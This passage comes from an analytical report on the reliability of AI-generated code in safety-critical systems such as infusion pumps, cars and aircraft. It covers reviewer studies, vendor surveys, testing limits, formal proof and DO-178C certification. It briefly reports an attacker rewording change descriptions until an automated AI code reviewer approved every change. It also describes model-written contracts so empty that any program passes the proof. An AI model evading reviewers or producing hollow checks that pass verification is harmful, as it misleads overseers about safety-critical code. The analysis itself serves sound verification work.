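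In this experiment, even a plain-English explanation that described the assertion exactly made no significant difference. People who read explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had no explanation, yet they were more confident (4.25 against 3.99). The drop in accuracy is significant only in comparison with exact explanations, but the rise in confidence is significant in comparison with no explanation. Incompleteness was also the most common fault that Xue and colleagues found in the reasoning of larger models, so a reviewer at work could easily encounter such explanations.

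In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people real proposed changes to a Python project, each with a model's recommendation to accept or reject it. The recommendation came alone, with review comments, or with both comments and notes on the lines that mattered most. Trust was highest with the full explanation, at 3.99 out of 5, but people agreed with the model most often, 89% of the time, when they saw the comments without the notes. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fuller explanations may have prompted people to question the model more. They did not measure whether people's decisions were right, so the results don't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

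Explanations placed right beside the code have had better results. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes Ivie, a tool that attaches short notes to code a model has just written. Programmers who used it answered 90.2% of questions about the code correctly, compared with 65.0% for those who had an ordinary chatbot in their editor. This doesn't contradict the experiment on assertions, because knowing what code does is a different skill from noticing that it does the wrong thing. An engineer could easily learn from a note beside `min(rate, 999)` that the routine has a cap and still not wonder whether 999 is the right number.

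Code reviewers in a design workshop described in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) said that agents don't explain why they chose a solution, what they assumed or which alternatives they had. The reviewers found it hard to judge whether the code met its requirements. They also objected that agents present every part of a large change as equally certain, which forces reviewers to check all of it with the same care.

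### What managers report

Several companies have surveyed engineers and their managers to try to find out how much poorly understood code ends up in real products, which none of these experiments shows. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports on a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes carried out for Undo, which sells debugging tools. In July and August 2026, 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies answered questions about their critical software.

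*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of leaders surveyed said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They estimated that 35% of AI-written code reached production before teams fully understood it. Their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and 79% of the leaders said releases were no faster than before AI.

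Other surveys paint much the same picture. They include Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*, New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), and one paid for by CodeRabbit, which Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes:

| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
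| Undo | Debugging tools | 300 engineering leaders | 81% had an AI-linked incident or outage in six months |
| Qodo | Code review tools | 500 US engineers and leaders | 89% of organisations had an AI-related incident |
| New Relic | Monitoring tools | Technology leaders | 78% reported more incidents with AI-written code |
| CodeRabbit | AI code review | 377 engineers and leaders | 45% called review capacity their biggest bottleneck |

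Each sponsor sells a remedy for the problem its survey found. The answers may still be honest, but a sponsor can influence which questions people are asked and which results get publicity.

Even with a neutral sponsor, these figures couldn't show that AI caused the incidents. Suppose that AI-written code is exactly as reliable as human code, and that AI wrote 47% of a company's code, the share JetBrains found for agents. If the company has *n* incidents in six months, each equally likely to hit any piece of code, the chance that at least one involves AI-written code is:

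1 − (1 − 0.47)^n

This gives 72% for two incidents and 85% for three, so companies with two or three incidents each would produce a figure close to Undo's 81% even if AI had made nothing worse. To show that AI had made things worse, someone would have to compare incidents per change in AI-written and human-written code for similar work, or randomly assign work to AI or to people.

People can also disagree about what caused an incident. Fortune (2026) describes a series of outages at Amazon and cites press reports that at least one involved changes made with AI help. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. An engineering leader answering a survey has to judge such questions from memory and may not have investigated them.

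The 35% figure has a different weakness, which is that it is a manager's estimate of what other people understand, and two managers could easily mean different things by "fully". It also lacks a comparison with human-written code, some of which has surely gone into production before the whole team understood it. Respondents to the CodeRabbit survey rated their own understanding, which is a little more reliable, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. Most respondents to New Relic's survey rated AI-written code above human code at review, although 78% reported more incidents after release. If both answers are right, reviewers may be missing faults, as the programmers did with the assertions, or teams may simply be releasing more code.

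### Teams that build critical software

Most of these surveys cover business software in general. In 2025, Black Duck, which sells security testing, surveyed 785 developers of embedded software, the software inside machines such as cars and medical devices. It found that 89% of teams used AI assistants, and that use continued in workplaces that had banned them.

The second finding is plausible. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the people in the no-AI group used AI anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did, so the researchers changed to another recruitment platform and began recording screens. If a manufacturer bans AI but doesn't monitor compliance, its process evidence could be wrong about who or what wrote the code. An investigator might then spend days looking for the engineer who chose the 999, when a model had generated it.

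Independent research inside safety-critical companies is scarce. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant for AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier, whose developers tried it on live safety-critical projects in C and C++. The assistant could both write and check code. The developers used the checking tool most, running it on their own existing code as well as on the model's. They did not fully trust the results, even though the assistant had scored well in tests. They were more cautious than the teams in New Relic's survey, where 62% of leaders said their teams ship AI-written code without checking it line by line. But this was a small pilot of a tool built around checking, and the developers were presumably more careful than usual. In *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025), an academic survey of 131 software professionals, respondents were also wary of releasing generated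 code without human oversight.

### Whether anyone needs to read the code

If people are unreliable reviewers, their time may be better spent on something else. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote the well-known programming book *Clean Code*, announced a strategy to "not read any of the code written by my agents". Reading it would have cancelled out the agents' speed. He instead imposed constraints on the agents, including several kinds of tests, quality measures and mutation testing, which plants faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. He had very high confidence in code that met all these constraints.

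Seemann, also a programmer and author, notes in *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026) that Martin has since backed away from this arrangement, but takes the original idea seriously anyway. Seemann first wondered how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then realized that reading had never guaranteed this either, since programmers misread code and reviews miss some faults. Seemann therefore argues, as people do about self-driving cars, that a process run by models only has to be better than the human one, not perfect. Seemann doesn't claim that models have reached this point, only that nothing in principle prevents it.

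The experiments support Seemann on the weakness of human review, but they cast doubt on Martin's alternative, because somebody has to decide whether the tests are right. If the agents write the tests too, the person in charge has to judge a model's assertions, and the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study accepted half of the wrong ones. If another agent judges the assertions instead, somebody still has to decide whether that agent is right. In the CodeRabbit survey, 47% said their organisations already have agents review code that those same agents wrote.

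Reading and testing also tend to miss different things. Seemann says the most common mistake in test-driven development, where programmers write the tests first, is failing to think of a test that is needed. An engineer might never think to test the pump at 1,200 ml/h, but would probably see the 999 when reading three lines of code. Reading would help less with 30,000 lines, because people skim. A company could reasonably let agents work unsupervised on a photo app and still insist that someone reads every line that can change a dose. Eleven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed already work similarly, handing tasks to a model more readily when the work is less critical, simpler or easy to check.

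Fewer faults would not settle who is responsible for the ones that remain. Seemann imagines a programmer in court who blames the model for a bug but admits to having approved the release. The judge replies, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you." Seemann expects people to take the risk anyway, and compares them to Danish Tesla drivers, who remain responsible for a car that mostly drives itself. For the pump, the engineer who signed the release would be responsible, even if they had never seen the 999.

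## How far tests and proofs can stand in for reasons

Martin's plan to ship code that nobody had read rests on an argument that, if correct, would remove most of the worry about black boxes. A pump's motor responds only to the program inside the pump. Two identical copies of the routine deliver the same drug at the same rate, even if a careful engineer wrote one and a model produced the other by a random draw. So once somebody has verified the code, it shouldn't matter why the author wrote it that way, or whether the author had any reasons at all.

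There is a strong case for accepting tests and proofs in place of reasons. A machine-checked proof is no less valid because a model found it. Engineers have given sincere and sensible reasons for a great deal of faulty code, so reasons are weak evidence that code works. Anyone who doubts a test result can also run the test again, which isn't possible with an engineer's thinking.

But the argument works only if "verified" means that the code will do the right thing whenever people use it. Tests and proofs both establish something narrower.

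### How much testing is enough

Suppose a program fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

After *n* hours without a failure, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is λn = 3, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

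λ ≤ 3 / n

Testing works well for modest reliability targets. To show that a pump's software fails less than once in 10,000 hours, a manufacturer needs 30,000 hours of operation without a failure, which 100 pumps can provide in under two weeks. For software that people's lives depend on from second to second, such as flight controls, the target may be less than one failure in a billion hours. Showing that takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation.

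In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a whole ten-hour mission. A program that just met it would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

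Repairing the bugs found in testing makes a program more reliable, but the bugs that remain are rarer, and each takes longer to find than the one before. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from this improvement in six programs from an earlier experiment. One of them failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trends continued, finding the last bug that had to be repaired to meet the target would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

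These figures assume a program that reads new data ten times a second. Slower programs are far easier to test, as Butler and Finelli also show. The pump routine needs to run only when someone sets a dose. If that happens once an hour, the target of one failure in a billion hours allows one wrong answer in a billion calls. A computer that runs the routine a million times a second could finish the necessary 3 billion tests in 50 minutes.

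But the tester needs 3 billion correct answers to compare the results with. For the very dilute bag, the formula gives 1,200 ml/h and the routine returns 999, and somebody has to decide which is correct, which depends on why the cap is there. The test inputs also have to resemble real use. If they never include a dilute bag or a mistaken unit, the routine will pass all 3 billion tests.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but the standard also states that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

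### Programs that fail together

Engineers have long hoped to get around the limits of testing by running several versions of a program and letting them vote. Suppose three versions each give a wrong answer once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about:

3p² = 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

With one run per second, the vote among the three versions would go wrong about once in 93 million hours, and the testing each version needs would be feasible. Writing three versions used to be expensive, but models have made it cheap. The weak point is the assumption that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without this assumption, the chance of the same system failing within an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

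Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each student. The researchers then ran every program on a million more inputs. Six programs never failed, and the rest each failed on less than 1% of the inputs, yet on some inputs eight programs failed at once. The students had also named much the same parts of the problem as the hardest.

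Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents. The agents wrote 69 programs, a third each in the languages Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of them passed the acceptance test. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the two experiments by counting the inputs, out of a million, on which two or more programs failed:

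| Programs | Expected if failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single agent-written program to 131 for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on less than one input. About 68% of the possible trios never failed, but the rest failed on about 416 inputs each, which is no better than a single program. A vote seems to have either removed the failures entirely or done nothing, depending on whether two of the three programs shared a mistake.

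The observed counts for the agents are almost the same in all three languages, so the shared mistakes probably came from the problem or its specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also attributes the students' shared failures partly to ambiguity in the specification, which people tend to resolve in the same way. If a specification for the pump routine didn't mention rates above 999, three models could easily agree on a silent cap, and their agreement would seem to confirm that the cap was correct.

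Neither experiment had one model review another's code. Models that make the same mistakes probably overlook some of the same ones too, but someone would have to measure how often. Automated reviewers also call for caution because their verdict on a change can depend on how its author describes it. In an experiment that *Generation and Verification* cites, an attacker who kept rewording the description got past the reviewer in every case.

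### Four checks on the same programs

A program can also pass a test while doing something dangerous. A C++ program, for example, may write past the end of a list and still print the right answer because the memory it overwrote didn't matter on that run. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in 8,918 C++ programs that solved 851 programming-contest tasks. Three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters wrote 7,223 of the programs, and people wrote the rest.

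The researchers checked the programs in four ways. They ran the contest tests and used two static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code. They then ran the programs again with sanitizers, extra checks that report a memory or arithmetic error as it happens. Finally, they used a bounded model checker, which covers every possible input but follows each loop for only a limited number of rounds, in this case ten.

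| Result | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 19% | 75% |
| Flagged by the first static analyser | 34–46% | 45% |
| Flagged by the second static analyser | 28–34% | 59% |
| Runtime violation reported by the sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Violation found by the model checker, where it reached a verdict | 57% | 60% |

Using sanitizers, Mahmud and colleagues found that the odds of a runtime violation were 2.15 times as high for AI-written programs as for human-written ones (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03), after adjusting for task difficulty and the share of tests each program passed. Showing the models two clean human solutions first made no measurable difference. A company that relied on static analysis would have judged the AI-written code at least as safe as the human code.

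The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because their programs were first drafts, while the human programs were solutions that the contests had already accepted. Among programs that passed all their tests, violations were rarer in AI-written code (14 of 764) than in human code (27 of 748). This doesn't show that models write safer code, because the AI-written programs in that group are a small selection, perhaps from easier tasks. But no manufacturer would knowingly ship the programs that failed, so the doubled odds overstate the danger of AI-written code that has passed its tests. Newer and larger models may also do better.

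The more lasting result is that the sanitizers and the model checker rarely flagged the same programs. Among programs that had run at least one test, at least one of the two checks flagged 1,817, but both flagged only 120. One reason is that the model checker reached a verdict on only 40% of all the programs. In one program, a counter overflowed after more than two billion rounds of a loop. The sanitizers reported the overflow on three of eight tests, but the model checker had stopped after ten rounds and found nothing wrong.

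The opposite happened with a program that read in a number *n* and calculated *n* − 1. The model checker reported that this overflows if *n* is the lowest number the computer can store, roughly minus two billion. The contest rules exclude that value, so whether the overflow counts as a fault depends on what the program is for, which a reader can't learn from the code.

### What a proof establishes

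Formal proof also covers the inputs that nobody would think of testing. Engineers first write a contract for each routine, made up of a precondition (what the caller must supply) and a postcondition (what the routine must then deliver). A proof tool turns the contract and code into logical statements, and a solver tries to prove each one. If it proves them all, the routine meets its contract for every input that satisfies the precondition.

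Here is a contract for the pump routine:

```
requires dose > 0, weight > 0, conc > 0
ensures  result <= 999
```

The routine meets this contract, and a proof tool could confirm it quickly. So does this one:

```python
def rate_ml_per_h(dose, weight, conc):
    return 0
```

A pump with this program would never deliver any drug, and the proof of it would be perfectly valid. A better contract has to tie the result to the prescription. Three possible postconditions give different verdicts on three programs:

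| Postcondition | Always returns 0 | Formula with the cap | Formula without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is at most 999 | Meets it | Meets it | Fails |
| The result equals the formula | Fails | Fails | Meets it |
| The result is the formula or 999, whichever is smaller | Fails | Meets it | Fails |

The second postcondition is much better than testing. A lookup table that passes a handful of tests would fail it, and so would the silent cap. Someone might write the third by reading the code and describing what it does. The code could then be proved to meet that postcondition and still give the underdose from the dilute bag.

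A proof tool can work out every entry in this table, but it can't choose the row. That depends on whether 999 is the pump's real limit. If it is, none of the three is quite right, and an engineer might write this instead:

```
requires dose > 0, weight > 0, conc > 0
requires dose * weight * 60 / (conc * 1000) <= 999
ensures  result == dose * weight * 60 / (conc * 1000)
```

The second line leaves higher rates for the rest of the software to handle. The proof of any code that calls the routine will now fail until that code does so, for example by warning the nurse. The cap becomes redundant, because no allowed input can trigger it.

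Models can write contracts too, and their contracts can be as empty as the first one above. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes a small C function that adds two numbers from a list and stores the sum at a memory address the caller chooses. A model wrote a contract for it whose postcondition was that the function returns 0 or −1, its codes for success and failure. The proof tool confirmed every statement, though the contract didn't mention the sum.

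A more advanced method produced a contract that named the one place in memory the function may change, and this contract also passed in full. But it allowed the caller to store the result on top of one of the two inputs. If the inputs are 3 and 5 and the result is stored over the 5, the function overwrites the 5 with a 3 before reading it, and stores 6 instead of 8. The contract lacked a condition that the memory for the result must not overlap the memory for that input.

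To address this, Zhou and colleagues extract such conditions from the code with ordinary program analysis and let the model write the contract around them. On 84 functions from real systems, 92.9% of the contracts had no errors in their memory conditions, compared with about a third for the best earlier method. This is a useful advance, but a contract derived from the code can only make explicit what the code already assumes. For the pump routine, it would presumably describe the cap precisely, whether or not the cap was correct.

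### Generating code and proving it

FORGE, a system that Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built around the model Claude Opus 4.8, is the most direct test of using proof on AI-written control software. The model writes Java from a list of requirements. Ordinary programs translate the Java into the languages of three proof tools, which look for different faults: broken contracts, states in which the controller can get stuck, and violations of conditions that should always hold. When a proof fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction to change a particular part of the Java, and the model tries again. Developers don't have to read the formal versions.

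Wei and colleagues tried this on controllers for three robots that other researchers had designed: a small ground vehicle (23 requirements), a safety system for an underwater vehicle (51), and a robot that searches for chemical leaks (81). The Java programs were about 220 to 620 lines long.

| How the model worked | Runs | Fully verified |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 30 | 0 |
| Repeated attempts, without the proof tools' results | 15 | 0 |
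| Repeated attempts, with the proof tools' results | 15 | 15 |

The successful runs took two or three rounds, with between one and fifteen minutes of checking per run. This impressive result suggests that proof tools can guide a model as well as check its code. The 0 out of 30 result is less informative, because the problems found in two of the systems don't show that the control logic was unsafe. All ten first attempts at the chemical detector failed to compile, and all ten for the ground vehicle contained a clash with a reserved word.

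The original version of FORGE also generated some contracts that a program returning zero would meet. These contracts consisted only of the word "true", which any program meets, so the first attempts would have counted as successes. Wei and colleagues strengthened the contracts and added an automatic audit that rejects empty ones.

A contract can pass that audit and still be wrong. FORGE derives its contracts from the Java that the model wrote, not directly from the requirements. If the model had used the wrong distance for avoiding a collision, the contract would probably contain the same wrong distance, and the proof would succeed. The model also records which requirement each class, method and field implements, and FORGE flags any public part of the code that has none. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this check catches missing implementations, not incorrect ones. It would probably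 also miss the 999 in the pump routine, because the number is in a method that has a requirement.

Proving a program correct can even add new unexplained lines to it. The chemical detector had a harmless final state in which it did nothing. Two of the tools accepted this state, but the third couldn't complete its proof, so FORGE prompted the model to add an idle step that the robot would repeat. A maintainer who later found that step would find no requirement for it, so someone would have to record that it was added for the proof tool.

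Results on general benchmarks have been much weaker. Wei and colleagues cite one, CLEVER, on which models could write and fully verify about 1 of 161 programs in the proof language Lean. On another, DafnyComp, success fell by 92% when a proof had to cover several functions that depend on one another. Both scores are probably out of date, because models produced many machine-checked proofs of open theorems in 2026. The DafnyComp result still points to a difficulty with larger programs, where every function relies on the contracts of others.

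### Trials in the car industry

Carmakers' trials have mostly relied on tests and rule checkers. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, in C++. The code had to compile and pass both a static analyser and unit tests. When the code failed a unit test, the researchers withheld the details so that the model couldn't tailor its code to that test. In three independent runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts, about half of them to pass the unit tests.

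All three programs then drove a simulated car behind another that behaved unpredictably. They mostly stayed 8 to 12 metres behind it and never braked harder than the limit of 5 m/s². Kirchner and Knoll had chosen a gap of 10 metres to balance safety and comfort. At 100 km/h a car covers that distance in 0.36 seconds, so the gap would be sensible only at low speed. They also used an international standard to derive a minimum gap that grows with speed. The simulation shows that the code keeps to the chosen distance, but whether that distance is right depends on the researchers' reasoning. They didn't attempt a formal proof, though they plan to add mathematical guarantees.

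Rule checkers provide a simpler kind of evidence. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots for checksum code that was "100% compliant" with MISRA C++, a set of rules that bans risky constructs in critical software. All five programs broke the rules, with 13 to 67 violations in 52 to 69 lines, and the program with the fewest violations didn't compile. Umer made only one request to each model, the models are now old, and 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line of test data. ChatGPT corrected one of the others when Umer pointed it out. Tools find this kind of fault easily, so it is among the least worrying in AI-written code.

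A good score from a rule checker can also mislead. The developers of AUMOVIO's coding assistant scored 822 functions with checkers that look for patterns in the text. The generated C code scored better than the code AUMOVIO's own engineers had shipped. *Generation and Verification* attributes this to how the checkers score code, not to better code. They leave out any rule that would require following data through the program.

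The same project shows how a reason can accompany code. In one training example for its model, a function rejects engine speeds below 800 or above 6,000 revolutions per minute. The prompt includes the full text of the requirement that sets this range, and a comment in the code gives the requirement's number. A reviewer who doubts the 6,000 limit can look it up, but can't do the same for the pump's 999.

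Companies have begun to sell code generation and proof together. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* (November 2026) advertises GNAT Foundry, which combines AI-written code with proof in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. The company promises to prove every line, under the headline "No One Should Trust AI to Write Their Code". This is a vendor's claim rather than a measured result. A buyer would also need to ask who writes the contracts, the specifications that the code is proved against, because a program that always returns zero can pass proof if its contracts are too weak.

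### The reasons a proof can't replace

The argument that only the finished code matters is right for much of a program. If the contract requires the correct rate, nobody needs to know why a model chose one way of calculating it over another. A maintainer can replace the calculation and rerun the proof without worrying that some odd-looking line served a forgotten purpose. Tests give similar but weaker protection. Human programmers seldom record their reasons for such details either, so proof may leave engineers better off than they were before models wrote code.

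A proof, however, only moves the question of why the limit is 999 from the code to the specification. An engineer who writes the limit into a contract still has to get it from the pump's manual and record where it came from. This is easier than explaining the code, because a contract can be much shorter than the program it governs, short enough for people to read in full. But the contract has to be based on something other than the code, or any mistake in the code will reappear in the contract.

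Other reasons concern the world outside the program. A proof about source code assumes that the compiler translates it correctly, that the processor works as its makers describe, and that a motor set to 15 ml/h delivers 15 ml/h. FORGE also assumes that its translation from Java preserves the program's meaning, which Wei and colleagues haven't proved. The pump contract assumes that the concentration someone types in matches the bag. If a nurse enters 16 mg/ml instead of 1.6, the routine returns 1.5 ml/h, which satisfies the contract, and the patient gets a tenth of the dose. Engineers need reasons to trust each of these assumptions, and most of those reasons come from measurements, manuals and experience with the equipment.

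Somebody also has to decide what to prove. The pump contract covers the rate but not how long the calculation takes, whether the alarm sounds, or whether another part of the software can change the rate afterwards. Leaving these out may be sensible if tests or separate hardware deal with them. After an overdose, an investigator would want to know who decided to leave them out and why, but the proof would not include that information.

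## Aircraft and spacecraft software

Aircraft makers have to document many of the decisions that a proof leaves out, such as what to check and which hazards to leave to other equipment. Regulators won't approve the software that moves an airliner's control surfaces based on the finished code alone. The manufacturer also has to show how its engineers got from the aircraft's requirements to that code. Anyone who uses a code-generating model to write this software therefore still has to supply the reasons behind the code.

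The rules for airborne software are in DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA issued in 2011 and that its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in Europe, and its 2017 guidance, *AMC 20-115D*, accepts the standard as one way to show that software complies with the law. The standard isn't itself a law, and a manufacturer can propose another way if it is equally safe.

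### Five levels

A safety assessment gives each piece of software a level, which depends on the worst effect its failure could have. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, sets out the levels and the number of objectives a manufacturer has to meet for each:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
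|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | The separate effect of every condition |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Much more work for the crew, or physical distress | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Slightly more work or less comfort | 26 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | None | Nothing |

Flight control computers are typically level A. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires more thorough tests and more checks by people who didn't do the original work. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing alone can't show that failures are as rare as they must be at this level, which is one reason regulators also want evidence about the development process.

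Before writing the software, the manufacturer also writes plans that cover the methods and tools its engineers will use. A code-generating model should therefore come up in discussions with the regulator before it has produced any code.

### One function, from requirement to object code

Take another invented case. An aircraft must not extend its flaps, the panels on the back of the wing that let it fly slowly enough to land, at speeds that would damage them. Engineers turn this into a software requirement, which says that the flaps extend only if the pilot has moved the lever and the speed is 200 knots or less. They then write a low-level requirement, detailed enough for a programmer to work from. A model reads it and writes this in C, where `&&` means "and":

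```c
bool extend_flaps(bool lever, int speed, int altitude)
{
    if (lever && speed <= 200 && altitude < 20000)
        return true;
    return false;
}
```

No requirement mentions altitude. The extra condition is plausible, since some airliners have a 20,000-foot limit for flaps, but nobody has said this one does. If a faulty sensor reported an altitude of 60,000 feet during the approach, the flaps would stay retracted and the pilots would have to land much faster than usual.

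Traceability offers the best chance of catching the condition. Level A requires links in both directions between the system's requirements, two layers of software requirements and the source code. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that code with no requirement behind it counts against the manufacturer even if it works correctly. (Zietsman is promoting a framework for the documents that govern AI systems, but the account of aviation's rules is useful on its own.) A reviewer who compares the condition with the requirement should therefore object to it. But if the links only connect whole functions to requirements, they won't expose the condition, because `extend_flaps` has a requirement. The automatic check in FORGE, the system that combines Java generation with proof, has much the same weakness.

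Tests may catch what the reviewer misses. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. Three tests would be enough for the flap requirement:

| Lever | Speed (knots) | Altitude (feet) | Do the flaps extend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 180 | 3,000 | Yes |
| Up | 180 | 3,000 | No |
| Down | 220 | 3,000 | No |

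These tests run every statement, which satisfies level C. The `if` comes out both true and false, which satisfies level B. Level A requires "modified condition/decision coverage", meaning the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The top two rows show this for the lever, and the first and last rows show it for the speed. No pair of rows shows it for the altitude, so an engineer has to account for the gap. Adding a test at 25,000 feet won't resolve this, because no requirement specifies what the flaps should do there. At levels B and C, coverage would look complete and the altitude condition would stay in the code.

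Even level A coverage can fail to flag an unexplained line. The pump's `min(rate, 999)` contains no visible condition. If other tests have already exercised both outcomes of `min`, the coverage figures will look normal, so only a reviewer who asked about the 999 would find the problem.

The compiler then turns the source code into object code, the instructions that the processor runs. It may add instructions that match no line of the source, such as a check that a position in a list exists. At level A, the standard requires the manufacturer to find these additions and verify them as well.

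An engineer who wants to keep the altitude condition can make it a requirement. Under DO-178C, a requirement is "derived" if it doesn't come directly from a higher one, and Khlaaf and colleagues use the word in the same sense. Reviewers have to check why the requirement exists, and the people who assess the aircraft's safety have to see it. They would probably ask what happens when the altitude sensor fails.

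Models could weaken this safeguard by writing the requirements too. *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026), a set of workshop slides from the aerospace software supplier Wind River, says AI can be useful for tasks such as working out the purpose of existing code and writing requirements for it. A model that did this for `extend_flaps` would presumably write that the flaps must not extend at or above 20,000 feet. Every link would then be in place, and the tests would reach full coverage. But the requirement would have come from the code it was supposed to justify, so reviewers would need to insist on a reason from another source, such as the wing's designers.

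### When a tool needs qualification

A manufacturer may rely on a tool's output without fully checking it only after tool qualification, which means showing the regulator that the tool is dependable enough for that use. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, sets out how to do this. The effort depends on what the tool could get wrong and on the level of the software. There are five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

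| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, where its results also justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A model that writes flight control code could put an error into level A software, so it would need TQL-1. Some conventional code generators have reached TQL-1. They turn engineering diagrams into C by fixed rules, and their makers can trace each rule to a requirement for the generator, just as an aircraft maker traces flight software to its requirements.

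Nobody can trace the weights in a language model to higher-level requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) makes this point about neural networks that run on the aircraft, but the difficulty is the same for a network that writes the aircraft's software.

Variable output is another obstacle. Engineers qualify a tool by testing it, and a test result is weaker evidence about the tool if the same request can produce different code next time. Zietsman makes a similar point about testing AI systems in general. A manufacturer could reduce the problem by turning sampling off, but small changes in a request's wording can still change the code, and engineers can't test every wording.

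Manufacturers also have to revisit a tool's qualification when the tool or its environment changes. According to Zietsman's summary of the rules, a manufacturer can freely reuse a qualified tool if nothing about it or its use has changed. If only the environment has changed, the manufacturer has to show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, someone has to work out which parts of the old qualification still hold and redo the rest. Engineers can trace what a change to a conventional tool affects, but retraining a model may change every parameter, so it is hard to tell which old results remain valid. A manufacturer could avoid this by keeping one version of an open-weight model for the life of the aircraft, but that model would fall further behind the best ones each year.

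Charrier also asks how a model's makers trained it, whether anyone can estimate its rates of false alarms and missed errors, and whether anyone can explain how it reaches a decision. Charrier concludes that a person has to stay involved until the qualification standard changes.

The obstacles are smaller for a model that only looks for faults. At TQL-5, a manufacturer mainly has to show that the tool works where engineers use it, and needs much less evidence about how its makers built it. Being a black box is therefore less of a disadvantage. The manufacturer would still need to know how often the model misses faults in flight software. If engineers carry out every other check as before, the model needs no qualification.

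### Checking everything instead

Human programmers aren't qualified in this sense either. Under DO-178C, other people check what they write, and a manufacturer can treat a model the same way. In a paper for a conference of aviation directors, EASA (2026) said of AI tools in general that a tool whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such checks, EASA said, the tool should have a qualification that matches the risk.

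The paper isn't binding and doesn't mention code generators specifically. But it is consistent with the reasoning behind DO-178C, and it appears to allow a model to write flight software as long as engineers trust its code no more than they trust human-written code.

A code-generating model speeds up the first draft, but the reviews, tests and coverage analysis stay the same. Rewriting code may even add to them. Umer compared two aerospace projects and found that the one working in short cycles needed 76% less effort per requirement, but its frequent code changes meant more verification work. A coding agent can rewrite a module in a minute, and each new version would need checking again.

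Full checking also depends on skilled reviewers, and participants in the studies by Kaufman and Murali and by Oertel and colleagues missed many faults. Reviewers of flight software should do better because they have more time, more colleagues and better tools, though neither study measured how much better. Flight software reviewers can also normally question a human author about details such as the altitude limit.

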